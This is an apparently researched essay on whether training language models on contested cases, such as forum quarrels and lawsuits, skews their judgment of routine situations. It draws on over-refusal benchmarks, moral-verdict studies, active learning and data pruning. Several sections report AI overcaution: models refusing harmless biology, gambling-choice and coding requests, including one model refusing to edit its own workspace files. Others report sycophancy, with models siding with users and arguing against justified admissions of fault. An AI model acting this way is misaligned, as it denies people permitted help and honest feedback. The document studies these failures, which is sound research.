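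Iqbal and colleagues tried the implicit prior on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for any options a user supplies. They varied how common each label was in five public datasets. The correction reduced the gap between Jev's stated confidence and its actual accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. But the gap on hate speech was about 28 points before they changed the mix of labels, and adjusting Jev's answers with labelled examples helped far more. None of these tasks involved judging everyday conduct, but the results suggest that an unfamiliar base rate may be a small part of a general model's error, and that developers need labelled cases to find the rest.

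Many developers also train a general model further on a narrower set of examples, which brings it closer to a classifier. Iqbal and colleagues compared one such model, Nimble-9B, with the model it was built from. The extra training made its confidence more accurate when it sorted users' requests, but the model scored 12 points lower on financial sentiment. A developer who trains a language model further on forum verdicts therefore can't predict from the 31 percent alone how its answers about routine situations will change, and has to compare its answers before and after the training.

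## What do language models misjudge about routine decisions?

If training on hard cases distorts a language model's judgment, the model should make mistakes about plain requests. It might refuse a harmless question, blame someone who did nothing wrong, or recommend a drastic step for a small problem. Of these mistakes, researchers have measured refusals best. Developers teach models to refuse by training them on many harmful requests, which are much rarer in ordinary use, so this training is closely parallel to training a classifier on forum quarrels.

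### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

*Over-refusal* is a model's refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures it with 250 such requests. Some use a violent word in another sense, as when a programmer wants to "kill" a running program. Others ask about weapons in a video game, or where to buy a can of coke. The test also includes 200 harmful counterparts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless requests.

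Llama 2, a model from Meta, refused 38 percent of the harmless requests outright and another 21.6 percent in part. It refused outright 24 of the 25 requests that put a violent act in a safe setting, such as a game. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to certain words. That would happen if "kill" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training.

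But training can't be the whole explanation, because cautious instructions can cause over-refusal without any retraining. Llama 2 came with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. When the researchers removed it, outright refusals of harmless requests fell from 38 to 14 percent. A Mistral model refused 0.8 percent of the same requests without a safety prompt and 9.6 percent with one. The test doesn't show how much of Llama 2's remaining 14 percent came from the requests it was trained on.

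Newer models have nearly stopped making these mistakes. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the prompts from XSTest and several later tests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). A reply counted as a refusal only if two other models both labelled it as one. The last column concerns a separate classifier that can stop a request before Anthropic's Opus 5 finishes a reply.

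| Test | Harmless prompts | Refusal rates of the six models | Opus 5 wrote a refusal | Classifier blocked Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

The low rates on XSTest may partly reflect developers' familiarity with the test, which they have been able to study since 2023. The high rates in the bottom rows come from prompts that researchers designed to look dangerous, so these tests are collections of hard cases. If one ordinary request in 200 looked as suspicious as a FalseReject prompt, and a model refused 30 percent of those and no others, it would refuse 0.15 percent of ordinary requests. Treating the test score as the general refusal rate would overestimate that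 rate by a factor of 200.

Refusal rates in real use are much lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. Beam refused 2.3 percent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 percent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 percent. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of over-refusal is probably lower still. Beam refused harmless requests on safety topics more often, but this caution did not extend to requests in general.

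Anthropic's own tests of harmless requests gave even lower refusal rates. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent, Opus 4.1 0.13 percent and Sonnet 4.5 0.05 percent, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Those requests all concerned potentially sensitive topics, so refusals in everyday conversation should be rarer.

### Where over-refusal is still common

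A low average refusal rate helps little if the refusals fall on the same people, such as biologists doing routine work. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 harmless biology research prompts, five times each, and the model refused 55 of the 60 times. It also refused all the borderline prompts, so it barely distinguished harmless prompts from borderline ones.

The problem varies greatly between models. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 answered all 1,490 routine requests about laboratory procedures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 percent. The two tests used different prompts, so they can't show that Anthropic's later model had improved.

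Some refusals have no plausible connection to danger. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure payoff came first. Neither the expected payoff nor its spread explained the refusals. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The order of two options can't make a choice more harmful, so something about the wording must have set off the safety filter. The filter gave no reason, so the cause is unknown.

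A programming task led to a similar mistake. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on research problems, found that Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code and refused to edit them until someone had checked them for malware. The researchers added a note telling every agent that the files were its own and that it should ignore system reminders suggesting otherwise, but Opus 4.7 still refused in one run. The model seems to expect attacks too often, though the reminders may have caused the mistake.

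Developers also accept some over-refusal on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses. The underlying model rarely over-refused. Earlier that year, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

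Refusing many harmless requests can be reasonable even if the classifier's probabilities are perfect. Suppose a developer thinks that answering one dangerous request does as much harm as refusing 1,000 harmless ones. Its system should then refuse any request with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous, and most of the requests it refuses may be harmless. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a system overestimates how common danger is. Testing for that requires comparing its estimated probabilities with how often such requests are dangerous.

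It also matters which part of the system a test measures, because users encounter both the model's refusals and the classifier's blocks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Of the 7,664 prompts that Jordan collected, some of them harmful, Opus 5 refused 790 and the classifier blocked another 794.

Over-refusal is the best evidence that models misread routine requests because those requests resemble hard cases. It is weaker evidence about their moral judgment, because a model can recognise that a request is harmless to nearly everyone and still be under instructions to refuse it.

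### Events that text leaves out

Before safety training, a language model learns from an enormous body of text that records what people found worth mentioning. Such text mentions unusual events more often, relative to their frequency, than ordinary ones, a tendency called *reporting bias*. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found that "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed" in a large collection of English text. A program that treated these word counts as the frequencies of events would estimate that murder is more common than breathing.

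In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi examined whether language models mistake how often text mentions an event for how often it happens. The models estimated the plausibility of ordinary but seldom mentioned events better than word counts did, because they could generalise from related text. But they overestimated very rare events. The models were far smaller than current ones, and the study tested judgements of plausibility rather than decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about routine decisions. A model could correctly estimate that very few headaches come from tumours and still recommend a scan to everyone with a headache.

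Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts, was trained on a mix of forum dilemmas and many short judgments about everyday conduct, so we can't tell from its mistakes alone whether the forum dilemmas caused them.

Researchers now use those everyday judgments, known as the Norm Bank, to test other models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, took 500 questions from it about whether an action is wrong. They added an unrelated story to the model's instructions, such as one about a foul smell. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that one small model, Qwen3-4B, gave to "It's wrong" by more than 20 percent on average. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no reliable change.

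The same models were steadier when they judged 250 AITA posts. The largest average effect was a 7.1 percent rise in one small model's verdicts that everyone was at fault. Length may explain the difference, since the irrelevant stories added to the prompts averaged 941 characters, compared with 57 for Norm Bank questions and 2,158 for AITA posts. These results are therefore weak evidence about training on hard cases, but they do show that a small model's verdict on a trivial act may depend on whatever else is in the prompt.

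### Verdicts on forum posts

AITA posts allow a closer comparison between models and people because thousands of readers have already judged the posts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023, a period chosen to avoid posts the models might have seen in training. Each model had to pick one of the forum's five verdicts and explain it in a paragraph. The table compares the two most common verdicts with those of the top-rated comments.

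| Judge | Poster not at fault (NTA) | Poster at fault (YTA) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit readers | 76.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% |

Developers trained all seven models on large amounts of text, yet the share of posters the models blamed outright ranged from 6 to 79 percent. Other differences between the models clearly mattered more than what their training had in common. The two most extreme results came from small models that may simply have handled the instructions badly. Mistral 7B, for example, judged that "no one" or "everyone" was at fault in three quarters of the posts.

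GPT-4 cleared almost exactly as many posters as readers did, but often not the same ones. Its agreement with readers on individual posts was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

More recent models also tend to excuse posters. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) tested five models from 2025, including Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 847 top-rated posts. They removed contested posts so that readers' verdicts would be clear. The models' majority vote cleared 36.0 percent of the posters readers had blamed and blamed 9.9 percent of those readers had cleared. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more lenient than people.

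That conclusion holds for their sample, in which readers had blamed just over half of the posters. The table applies the same two error rates to other mixtures of blamed and blameless people. The middle row uses the proportions of the two main verdicts in the posts from 2022 and 2023. The last row is for a hypothetical group in which only 3 percent of people deserve blame, as in the earlier example of routine situations.

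| Share whom readers would blame | Share whom the models would blame | Of those the models blame, share whom readers would clear |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 39% | 12% |
| 18% | 20% | 41% |
| 3% | 12% | 83% |

With the forum's usual mixture, the models would blame slightly more people than readers do, and many of the people they blamed would be the wrong ones. In the bottom row, they would blame nearly four times as many people as they should. The excess grows because mistakes about innocent people increasingly outnumber mistakes about guilty ones as fewer people deserve blame, not because the models become harsher.

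The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that models would blame people in quiet situations as often as they blame innocent posters in a quarrel. Models should make fewer mistakes about routine acts, since many are plainly fine, but a developer can't measure that lower error rate by testing on AITA.

### Agreement and consensus

Models do best on AITA posts where nearly all readers agree, which are the closest thing on the forum to plain cases. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with readers on 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as readers had judged it, then measured the difference between the share of readers and the share of the model's answers that called the conduct acceptable.

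The best single models differed from readers by 0.25 on average, and a panel that pooled several models differed by 0.22. The differences were small when at least 90 percent of readers agreed and grew steadily as consensus fell, to about 0.34 for the GPT models on the most divided posts. On those posts, the models often gave the same answer every time, usually "acceptable".

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose a model always gives the verdict that most readers favour. It differs from readers by 0.05 on a post where 95 percent of them agree and by 0.45 on a post where 55 percent agree, although it sides with the majority both times. The growing difference shows that models fail to reproduce disagreement, which matters to people who want to hear both sides. It doesn't show that models make more mistakes about divided posts, where there may be no right answer.

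The result is evidence against the idea that models do badly on everything except hard cases. But even the most one-sided AITA post describes a conflict that somebody thought worth posting. To prevent models from relying on memory, Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite 22,451 posts and kept only the 7 percent that the rewriting model never identified as coming from AITA. Those posts may be less typical of the forum, though they could also be closer to the questions people ask a chatbot.

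Another experiment suggests that models' verdicts are least stable when they find nobody at fault, which is the verdict routine situations would usually need. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from early 2025, then made small changes to the posts and asked again. The models changed their verdict 54.0 percent of the time when they had first found nobody at fault, compared with 8.9 percent when they had first blamed the other person in the story.

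In one post, a man wrote that his girlfriend, who gets anxious after drinking caffeine, had asked him to make her Earl Grey, and he had asked whether she was sure. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models blamed him, although the facts about the tea were the same. A user who mentions such an episode in passing could be told either that it was nothing or that he was being paternalistic.

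This result comes closer than most to showing an error about ordinary life, but it is weak evidence about selected cases, partly because the post was on AITA only after the couple had argued. Verdicts of "nobody at fault" may also be unstable because those posts are close calls, not because models expect somebody to be at fault.

### Siding with the person who asks

A rival explanation for the models' leniency towards posters is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models endorsed both sides of nearly half of AITA conflicts when each side presented its own view. On this account, the error comes from training models to please users, not from the selection of recorded cases.

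However, training on selected cases could produce the same behaviour. Readers clear most people who post on AITA, partly because people who know they are in the wrong rarely ask. A model that learned this pattern would tend to side with the person telling the story. It would also look lenient on Li and colleagues' sample, where readers had blamed about three times the usual share of posters. The same prior shift affects simple classifiers, but here it would lead to too little blame.

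Changing who tells the story should help to separate a bias towards the narrator from other causes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model rewrite each post in the third person, so that nobody was asking about their own conduct. Verdicts changed 27.3 percent of the time. If models favoured the narrator, they should have blamed the poster more often in the rewritten versions. They became less likely to blame either person alone and more likely to blame both or neither. Since a verdict against both also blames the poster, the result doesn't clearly support or rule out a bias towards the narrator.

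Adding a sentence in which the poster claimed to have done nothing wrong raised the share of verdicts against the poster by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a model that simply agreed with its user would have lowered it.

How the question was asked had a much larger effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a sample of 1,200 posts and edited versions, with equal numbers of four verdicts. The models blamed the poster alone 38.2 percent of the time when they had to choose a label, but 9.2 percent when they received only the story and could answer freely. Another 21 percent of the free answers assigned no blame. Most offered reassurance and practical advice instead.

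Another model sorted the free answers into the five labels, and two people who checked a sample agreed on the label only 66 percent of the time. They agreed 89 percent of the time on the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the poster, so the drop in blame when models answered freely is too large to be a sorting error. People who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually give it a list of verdicts, so tests that force a choice can make models seem to blame people more often than they do in ordinary use.

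Conversation seems to make models more lenient. In *BayesBench* (2026), models heard AITA stories over several turns, either as passive observers or while talking with a simulated user. Talking with the user made models' final verdicts less accurate when the poster was at fault. For most models, though, average accuracy over guilty and innocent posters barely changed, which suggests a shift in the poster's favour more than a general loss of judgment. In 6 to 20 percent of the turns in which simulated users admitted fault, models argued against a justified admission.

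These results are reassuring about the worry that quarrels teach models to see wrongdoing everywhere, but they also suggest that models may not tell people who behaved badly that they did, even when those people want to know.

### Do models escalate relationship problems?

A model that blames nobody could still give overly drastic advice about what to do next. The forum r/relationship_advice would be a likely source of such advice, because voters there reward blunt replies and often tell people to leave. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared the top-rated comments on 11,565 of the forum's posts with advice from four inexpensive models, using word lists to measure how far each reply leaned towards leaving a partner. It also looked separately at 153 posts on which at least 70 percent of the comments used the language of leaving. Many of these posts involved abuse or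 infidelity.

| Source of advice | Leaning towards leaving, all posts | Leaning towards leaving, 153 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

All four models' advice leaned less towards leaving than the forum's comments did. The gap was wider on the 153 posts, but van Nuenen chose those posts because commenters favoured leaving, which raises the commenters' score. Better evidence that the models held back from recommending leaving comes from 891 posts that all four classified as involving some kind of harm. On those posts, the models' advice scored 0.39 towards leaving and the comments scored 0.64. On posts that none of the models classified as involving harm, their advice scored 0.28.

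The forum isn't a neutral standard either, because its posts come from people with troubled relationships and its votes push the most decisive reply to the top. Some of the models' caution may therefore be an improvement on the forum's advice. When van Nuenen asked the models to answer as its commenters would, the gap between the models and the forum in how often they recommended leaving a relationship shrank by 38 percent. The models could give more drastic advice but didn't by default, which suggests their later training had made them more cautious.

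The models did make one mistake that looks like escalation, which was to use the vocabulary of therapy, such as "boundaries" and "healing", on almost every topic. The forum's commenters used it on emotional topics but rarely on practical ones. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed dividing it in proportion to income, at about 60 to 40. One model treated this as a question about the relationship, and wrote about honouring one's boundaries around financial security while staying open to the partner's perspective.

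This is good evidence about a style of reply in four inexpensive models, as measured by word lists. It only weakly links that style to training on selected cases, because commenters on a forum full of troubled relationships didn't make the same mistake. The style may come from training models to sound caring.

### Separating the training cases from other causes

All of these studies tested finished models, whose developers had trained them on forum posts mixed with many other kinds of text and then trained them further. None of the studies can isolate the effect of recorded hard cases. An experiment could do so by training separate copies of one model on different cases.

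Researchers could train one copy of a language model on contested forum posts and another on ordinary situations. They could collect the ordinary situations by signalling people at random times, as Hofmann and colleagues did, and then asking others to judge the reports. Both copies would need the same number of examples, of similar length, and the same list of verdicts, including one for situations that raise no moral question. Researchers would then test both copies and the original model on new routine situations and new contested posts, asking for open-ended advice as well as verdicts.

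The contested posts and the ordinary situations would differ in how often they contain wrongdoing as well as in the kind of situation they describe. Training four copies of a model could separate these effects. Two would train on contested posts, one with blame in 10 percent of the examples and one with blame in 50 percent, and the other two would train on ordinary situations with the same percentages. If only the share of blame mattered, the two copies trained with 50 percent would make similar mistakes, and correcting for prior shift should remove most of them. If the kind of situation mattered, a copy trained on contested posts would misjudge routine situations even when its share of blame matched that of a copy trained on ordinary situations.

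The experiment would support the idea that hard cases mislead models only if the copy trained on contested posts blamed more innocent people in routine situations than both the copy trained on ordinary posts and the original model. Without the comparison to the original model, a difference between the copies could mean that the ordinary posts helped, not that the contested ones did harm. If the two copies made equally many mistakes, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as a tendency to flatter users or the effect of the original safety training.

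The test would have to be large, because mistakes about routine situations are probably rare. Suppose one copy wrongly blames 3 percent of people and another 4 percent. If the copies judged different routine situations, researchers would need about 5,300 per copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With 250 situations, the number of harmless requests in XSTest, they would usually miss it.

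## When are hard cases the right cases to collect?

Hard cases are poor evidence of how often people do wrong, but they can be the best evidence of where the line between right and wrong lies. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much notice a guest should give before cancelling dinner at a friend's house. She learns much more from a guest who cancels a few hours ahead than from one who cancels a month ahead, because everybody already excuses a month's notice.

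### Finding a line with few questions

In *active learning*, a program chooses which cases people judge, instead of asking them about a random sample. Suppose that cancellations fall evenly over the 24 hours before dinner, and that a panel condemns every guest who gives less than five hours' notice and excuses the rest. A researcher who doesn't know the cutoff first asks the panel about 12 hours' notice. The panel excuses it, so the cutoff must be lower, and she asks about six hours. The panel excuses that too, so she asks about three hours, which it condemns, and then about four and a half. Each answer halves the range in which the cutoff can lie, so after ten answers the range is 1.4 minutes wide.

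Ten random cancellations would leave her with a range of about four hours on average, because most would fall far from the line and only the closest one on each side limits the range. She would need about 2,000 random cancellations to do as well as with ten chosen ones.

The same arithmetic holds for any line on a single scale. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* that a learner that accepts an error rate of $\epsilon$ needs verdicts on about $1/\epsilon$ random cases but only about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ chosen ones, so about 20 chosen cases can replace a million random ones. *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an exact count for one such method, in which $\log_2(m) + 1$ chosen verdicts replace $m$ random ones, so 11 replace 1,024.

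Recorded wrongs are also useful starting points when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose a neighbour's baby naps for 15 minutes at the same time every day, and ringing the doorbell is wrong only then. Someone who asked about random times of day would need 96 questions on average to find one bad moment. After that, at most 20 more would find the start and end of the nap to the minute, by repeatedly halving the time on either side. A single complaint from the parents would replace the first 96 questions. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) uses the problem of finding an interval on a line to show that a learner who can ask for a counterexample may need exponentially fewer answers than one who can only ask whether particular cases are wrong. Complaints and lawsuits give such counterexamples to anyone who thinks a practice is harmless.

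### What trials reveal about a legal standard

If Priest and Klein are right, the parties to lawsuits unintentionally carry out a similar search by settling the obvious disputes and leaving the courts to decide those near the decision standard. In the earlier example, where parties tried only disputes within 0.1 of the standard, a reader who knew the facts and verdict of each trial could place the standard very precisely, because cases just on either side of it would have opposite verdicts. But the reader would learn almost nothing about how common violations were, because plaintiffs won about half of these trials whether they would have won 16 percent of all disputes or 50 percent.

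Whether this ignorance matters depends on what the next person says. If a driver reports doing 34 miles an hour in a 30 zone, anyone can judge him against the limit, however many other drivers speed. If another driver says only that he "got home quickly", a judgment about him has to rest on how fast people who say this usually drive, which trials can't show. People who mention their conduct to a chatbot in passing often leave out the deciding facts in the same way.

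Real court records are also less informative about where the legal line falls than the model implies. The Taiwanese borrowers who never came to court had mostly just failed to pay, so their cases show little about the limits of contract law. Appeal courts' published opinions should be more informative, because the rules on publication favour close cases.

### Two ways the search can fail

A program that examines only cases near its current guess can miss the right dividing line. Dasgupta gives an example with four groups of cases on a scale, which could measure how late people return a borrowed suit.

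| How late | Share of cases | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 45% | All acceptable |
| A week | 5% | All wrong |
| Two weeks | 5% | The earlier half acceptable, the later half wrong |
| Months | 45% | All wrong |

The pattern is odd but possible, for instance if the owners who were kept waiting a week had weddings to attend. A few random cases will probably all come from the two large groups, so the program draws its first line between them, among the two-week cases. It then requests labels for the cases nearest that line, moves the line slightly and repeats. It never requests labels for the week-late cases, because it is already confident that they are acceptable. Its final line gets all of them wrong, which is 5 percent of the total. A line between a day and a week would get only 2.5 percent wrong, but the program would not discover this by requesting more labels near its first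 line.

A more cautious program keeps every line that fits the answers so far and asks about any case on which those lines disagree, so it would ask about the week-late cases. Another remedy, from Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford's *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, is to choose cases at random with unequal chances and weight each one by the inverse of its chance. A case that had a 10 percent chance of selection counts ten times. The program can do this because it set the chances itself, whereas nobody knows how likely a quarrel was to be recorded.

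The search can also fail because the judges disagree. The imaginary dinner panel always gave the same verdict on the same case, so its cases could be close without being contested. If 55 percent of people would condemn a guest who gave five hours' notice, one person's answer is barely better than a coin toss. A sample needs about 270 people to have a 95 percent chance that its majority matches the population's. If 95 percent of people agree, one person is enough. Contested cases are expensive to label properly, and a developer who pays for three opinions on each will collect many verdicts that a different three people would have reversed.

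Dasgupta reports a proof that disagreement limits how much any method of choosing cases can reduce the number needed. If even the best available line conflicts with a tenth of the verdicts, and the learner must come very close to that line, choosing cases cuts the number by a factor of about ten at most, far less than the reduction from a million to 20. Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023) recovers the large reduction by letting the program decline to judge uncertain cases for a small penalty. An advice system could similarly tell the user that people are split, which is more useful than a confident verdict copied from a 55 percent majority.

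### Which examples to keep for training

Developers often have more labelled examples than they want to train on, and choosing which ones to discard is called *data pruning*. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that the best choice depends on how much data there is to start with. It is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce.

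Sorscher and colleagues derived this for a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard, and those far from it are easy. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs, which a learner with little data needs first. After that, more easy examples add nothing, while hard ones refine the boundary's position. They then saw the same switch from easy to hard examples in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Earlier researchers had recommended keeping hard examples regardless of how much data there was, probably because they had always started from large datasets.

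The result gives developers of language models a good reason to collect hard cases. A general model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, so another thousand examples of people returning library books on time will improve it little. In one of Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, a network pretrained on a much larger image collection learned CIFAR-10 as well from a well-chosen tenth of the images as from all of them.

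Their paper also contains two warnings. The first is that the examples must be ranked accurately by difficulty. If the ranking program uses a boundary tilted 10 degrees from the true one, which would misclassify about 6 percent of examples, then keeping less than 24 percent of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, that threshold rises to 46 percent. The second is that selecting for difficulty can cause a prior shift. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, every ranking method they tried made the classes more unequal in size, which made the trained networks worse, and they had to rebalance the classes to fix it.

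Later work has narrowed the finding. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally do badly when they keep 30 percent of the data or less. In the theory that Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) present in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, hard examples are best if the labels are accurate and data are plentiful, but easy ones are best if the labels come from a flawed source. A labeller whose boundary is slightly off makes its mistakes near the true boundary, where the hard cases are. If it gets 5 percent of all cases wrong, and all those mistakes fall among the hardest 20 percent, keeping only that 20 percent leaves a training set with a quarter of its labels wrong.

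In a test of this on ImageNet, one network labelled the pictures used to train another. Training the second network on only the easy pictures worked better when the labelling network had learned from 160,000 pictures, but training it on only the hard ones worked better when the labelling network had learned from 1.2 million. Forum verdicts on moral quarrels are probably more like the weaker network's labels, because readers hear one side of the story and the official verdict may rest on a narrow majority.

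Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain why language models sometimes do better at mathematics with less training data and sometimes with more. A model trained on 1,000 selected examples solved 56.7 percent of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 53.3 percent after training on the full set of 59,000. But on the hardest AIME problems, scores rose from 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples to 64.9 percent with a million. They suggest that the original model already handled most problems well and needed only refinement there, but was weak on the hardest ones and needed many more examples. This explanation is plausible, but the figures come from different studies with different training sets, so they are not a strong test of it.

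*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves that the best strategy for training a linear classifier with $N$ features, accurate labels and far more than $N$ examples is to keep only the $2N$ hardest examples. With 40 features and 4,000 examples, that means training on 80. The test error then shrinks in proportion to $N/P$, where $P$ is the original number of examples, whereas training on all of them with the same standard method gives an error that shrinks only with the square root of $N/P$. Quadrupling the original number of examples therefore quarters the error when training on the hardest $2N$, but only halves it when training on all of them.

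These studies don't show that a developer can train on court cases or forum posts alone. In all of them, someone had the whole pool of examples, measured how hard each one was and then chose which ones to train on. Courts and forums select for conflict rather than difficulty, and discard the other cases before anyone can measure how hard they are. The proofs also assume one flat boundary with nothing unexpected far away from it, so that a learner who knows the boundary can safely extrapolate to easy cases. That assumption can fail. For example, a rule learned from overpriced dinners wrongly condemns the person who asks friends for $400 towards a shared holiday flat.

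### Starting from clear cases

An older tradition in ethics starts with clear cases instead. *Casuistry* settles moral questions by comparing particular cases, and theologians and lawyers developed it between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, as Feng and colleagues recount. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*. In their account, a casuist begins with a paradigm, a case so clear that nobody seriously doubts the verdict, and then changes one circumstance after another until the verdict becomes doubtful.

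In an example from Plato's *Republic*, a friend lends you weapons, goes mad, and then asks for them back. One paradigm is that you should return what you borrowed, and that duty still counts here. But the case also resembles another paradigm, that you shouldn't hand a weapon to someone likely to hurt people with it. The casuist has to say which paradigm the case resembles more and why, and couldn't do so without the two clear cases to compare it with.

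Jonsen and Toulmin drew partly on their experience with a 1970s American commission on medical research ethics. Its members held very different moral and religious views, but they often agreed about particular cases and disagreed only when they tried to explain why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, sees them as a way to guide AI systems for people who don't share a philosophy, because a system could learn from verdicts that people accept for different reasons.

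Casuistry got a bad reputation in the 1650s, when the French philosopher Blaise Pascal ridiculed Jesuit casuists for excusing almost anything. A clever reasoner can move from a clear case to an outrageous conclusion by steps that each look harmless. This is harder when there are clear cases on both sides of the line, because someone reasoning step by step from an obviously permissible loan will eventually reach a case that similar steps from an obvious theft would condemn.

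The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described legal rules in a similar way. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The word "vehicle" has a settled core of meaning, which includes cars, surrounded by a *penumbra* of doubtful cases such as bicycles and roller skates. A judge can just apply the rule to cases in the core, but in the penumbra she has to choose, perhaps by asking what the rule was for. If the town council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, she might ban bicycles and allow tricycles. Her decision becomes a precedent, and over the years such decisions settle more of the doubtful cases.

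Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, doubted that the core was so settled. He asked whether the rule would forbid mounting a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle, yet keeping the memorial out seems to miss the point of the rule. If Fuller is right, even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose, which usually goes unstated. But the memorial is puzzling only because everyone knows the rule forbids driving a truck through the park, so Fuller's objection also relies on a clear case.

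The disagreement with active learning is smaller than it looks. The researcher who found the dinner line in ten questions had already learned from clear cases that notice was what mattered, and that a month was enough and a minute was not. Suppose she had instead collected only cancellations made between four and a half and five and a half hours ahead, and a real panel had decided these mostly by the guest's excuse. She would have concluded that excuses matter and notice hardly does, which is true within that hour but false for dinner guests in general. Collecting only close cases can hide the factor that decides ordinary ones, because that factor barely varies among them.

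Sorscher and colleagues' result also suggests collecting easy examples while data are scarce and hard ones afterwards. This is only an analogy, since they studied images and artificial data, but the same reason applies here. A learner has to know roughly where a boundary is before cases near it can help.

### How existing projects choose their cases

The case repository project of Feng and colleagues started with penumbral cases, questions on which many values, sometimes conflicting ones, could affect what an AI system should answer. In six online workshops in August 2023, 20 legal experts considered these seed cases alongside five kinds of reply, from a warning about a content violation to a detailed answer with specific facts. One of the five was a follow-up question, which the trolley tests of language models didn't offer. The experts discussed which replies were appropriate and which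 facts would change their minds. For the mobile-game company that sells its users' data, those facts included whether any users were minors and where the company operated.

GPT-4 then varied one such fact at a time. If the fact is a user's age, the variations can show the age at which people's verdicts change. This is a less efficient way to find the line than halving, because the model writes all the variations at once. Fifteen evenly spaced ages require 15 verdicts, while halving would require four. The project also asks members of the public to rate replies and repair badly written cases. Although the process starts by looking for contested questions, Feng and colleagues expect some ambiguous cases to make weak precedents, either because they leave out key details or because people have no firm view of them.

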